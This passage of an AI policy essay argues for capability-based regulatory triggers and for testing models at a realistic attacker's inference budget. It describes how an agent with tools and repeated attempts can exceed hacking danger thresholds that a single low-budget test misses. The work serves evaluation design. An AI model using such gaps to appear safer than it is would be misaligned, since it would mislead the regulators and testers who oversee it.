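The other main alternative is a capability threshold, which imposes duties when a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Several people argued for this in 2026. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, calls training compute a workable proxy but wants evolving definitions focused on capability. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, objects that models with identical capabilities can face different rules, partly because reasoning models use much of their compute when answering. Maldonado wants Congress to have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

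This approach sets a capability threshold, which specifies what a model must not be able to do without safeguards, and treats inference compute only as a condition of the test. Nobody has to decide how many inference FLOP are too many, meter customers, or convert inference into training compute. Differences between tasks also need no special rule, because the test scores already reflect them. A larger inference budget raises a model's hacking score but leaves its score for medical conversations almost unchanged.

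The budget still matters, because a low one can make a dangerous model look safe. Caparelli Piochi would test models at the largest budget available in deployment. The paper's poster gives the example of a hacking agent built on a model below the training threshold. Alone and with a standard budget, the model scores below the danger level, but as an agent it can run code, look up newly disclosed vulnerabilities and try one attack after another. The test therefore has to include the agent's tools as well as its tokens.

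A developer's own limit on inference compute isn't always enough, because customers can start again after reaching it and open-weight models have no limit. Testers should also consider what an attacker could afford. Suppose each hacking attempt costs $10 and has a 1 in 200 chance of success. A test with five attempts has a 2.5 per cent chance of producing at least one success. An attacker with $10,000 can make 1,000 attempts, which raises the chance to 99 per cent.

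Testers could instead keep raising the budget until the score stops improving. This works for some subjects, but AISI's computer-task scores were still rising at the largest budget. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time, so any fixed budget would go out of date. A sensible rule would use the larger of the developer's limit and a realistic attacker's budget, and let testers stop early if the score had clearly levelled off. The larger budget may waste some money, but it makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability.

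Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a serious objection to using capabilities as the trigger. If discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. Experts also disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them, and some dangerous traits may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still consider a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities, but would word it cautiously.

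The incentive problem largely disappears if who has to test depends on something else. Arnold and Bernardo recommend using compute as the first filter and capability tests as the second. A spending trigger could also serve as the first filter, and would cover the smaller reasoning models of large companies. Either way, the law should specify the testing budget or let a regulator set it, since a company that chooses its own could set it too low to find anything.

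Testing every model would remove the need for a filter, but Transformer argues that this would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that are obviously harmless. That is a strong argument against requiring full evaluations for every model, but a short screening test could be much cheaper. A hundred hacking tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000 at AISI's average price. A law could require this test only for models sold for long agent runs, and require full testing only if the results were worrying. The developer's token limit would then determine which models are screened. Transformer also allowed for such a role, suggesting that regulators could consider inference compute alongside training compute.
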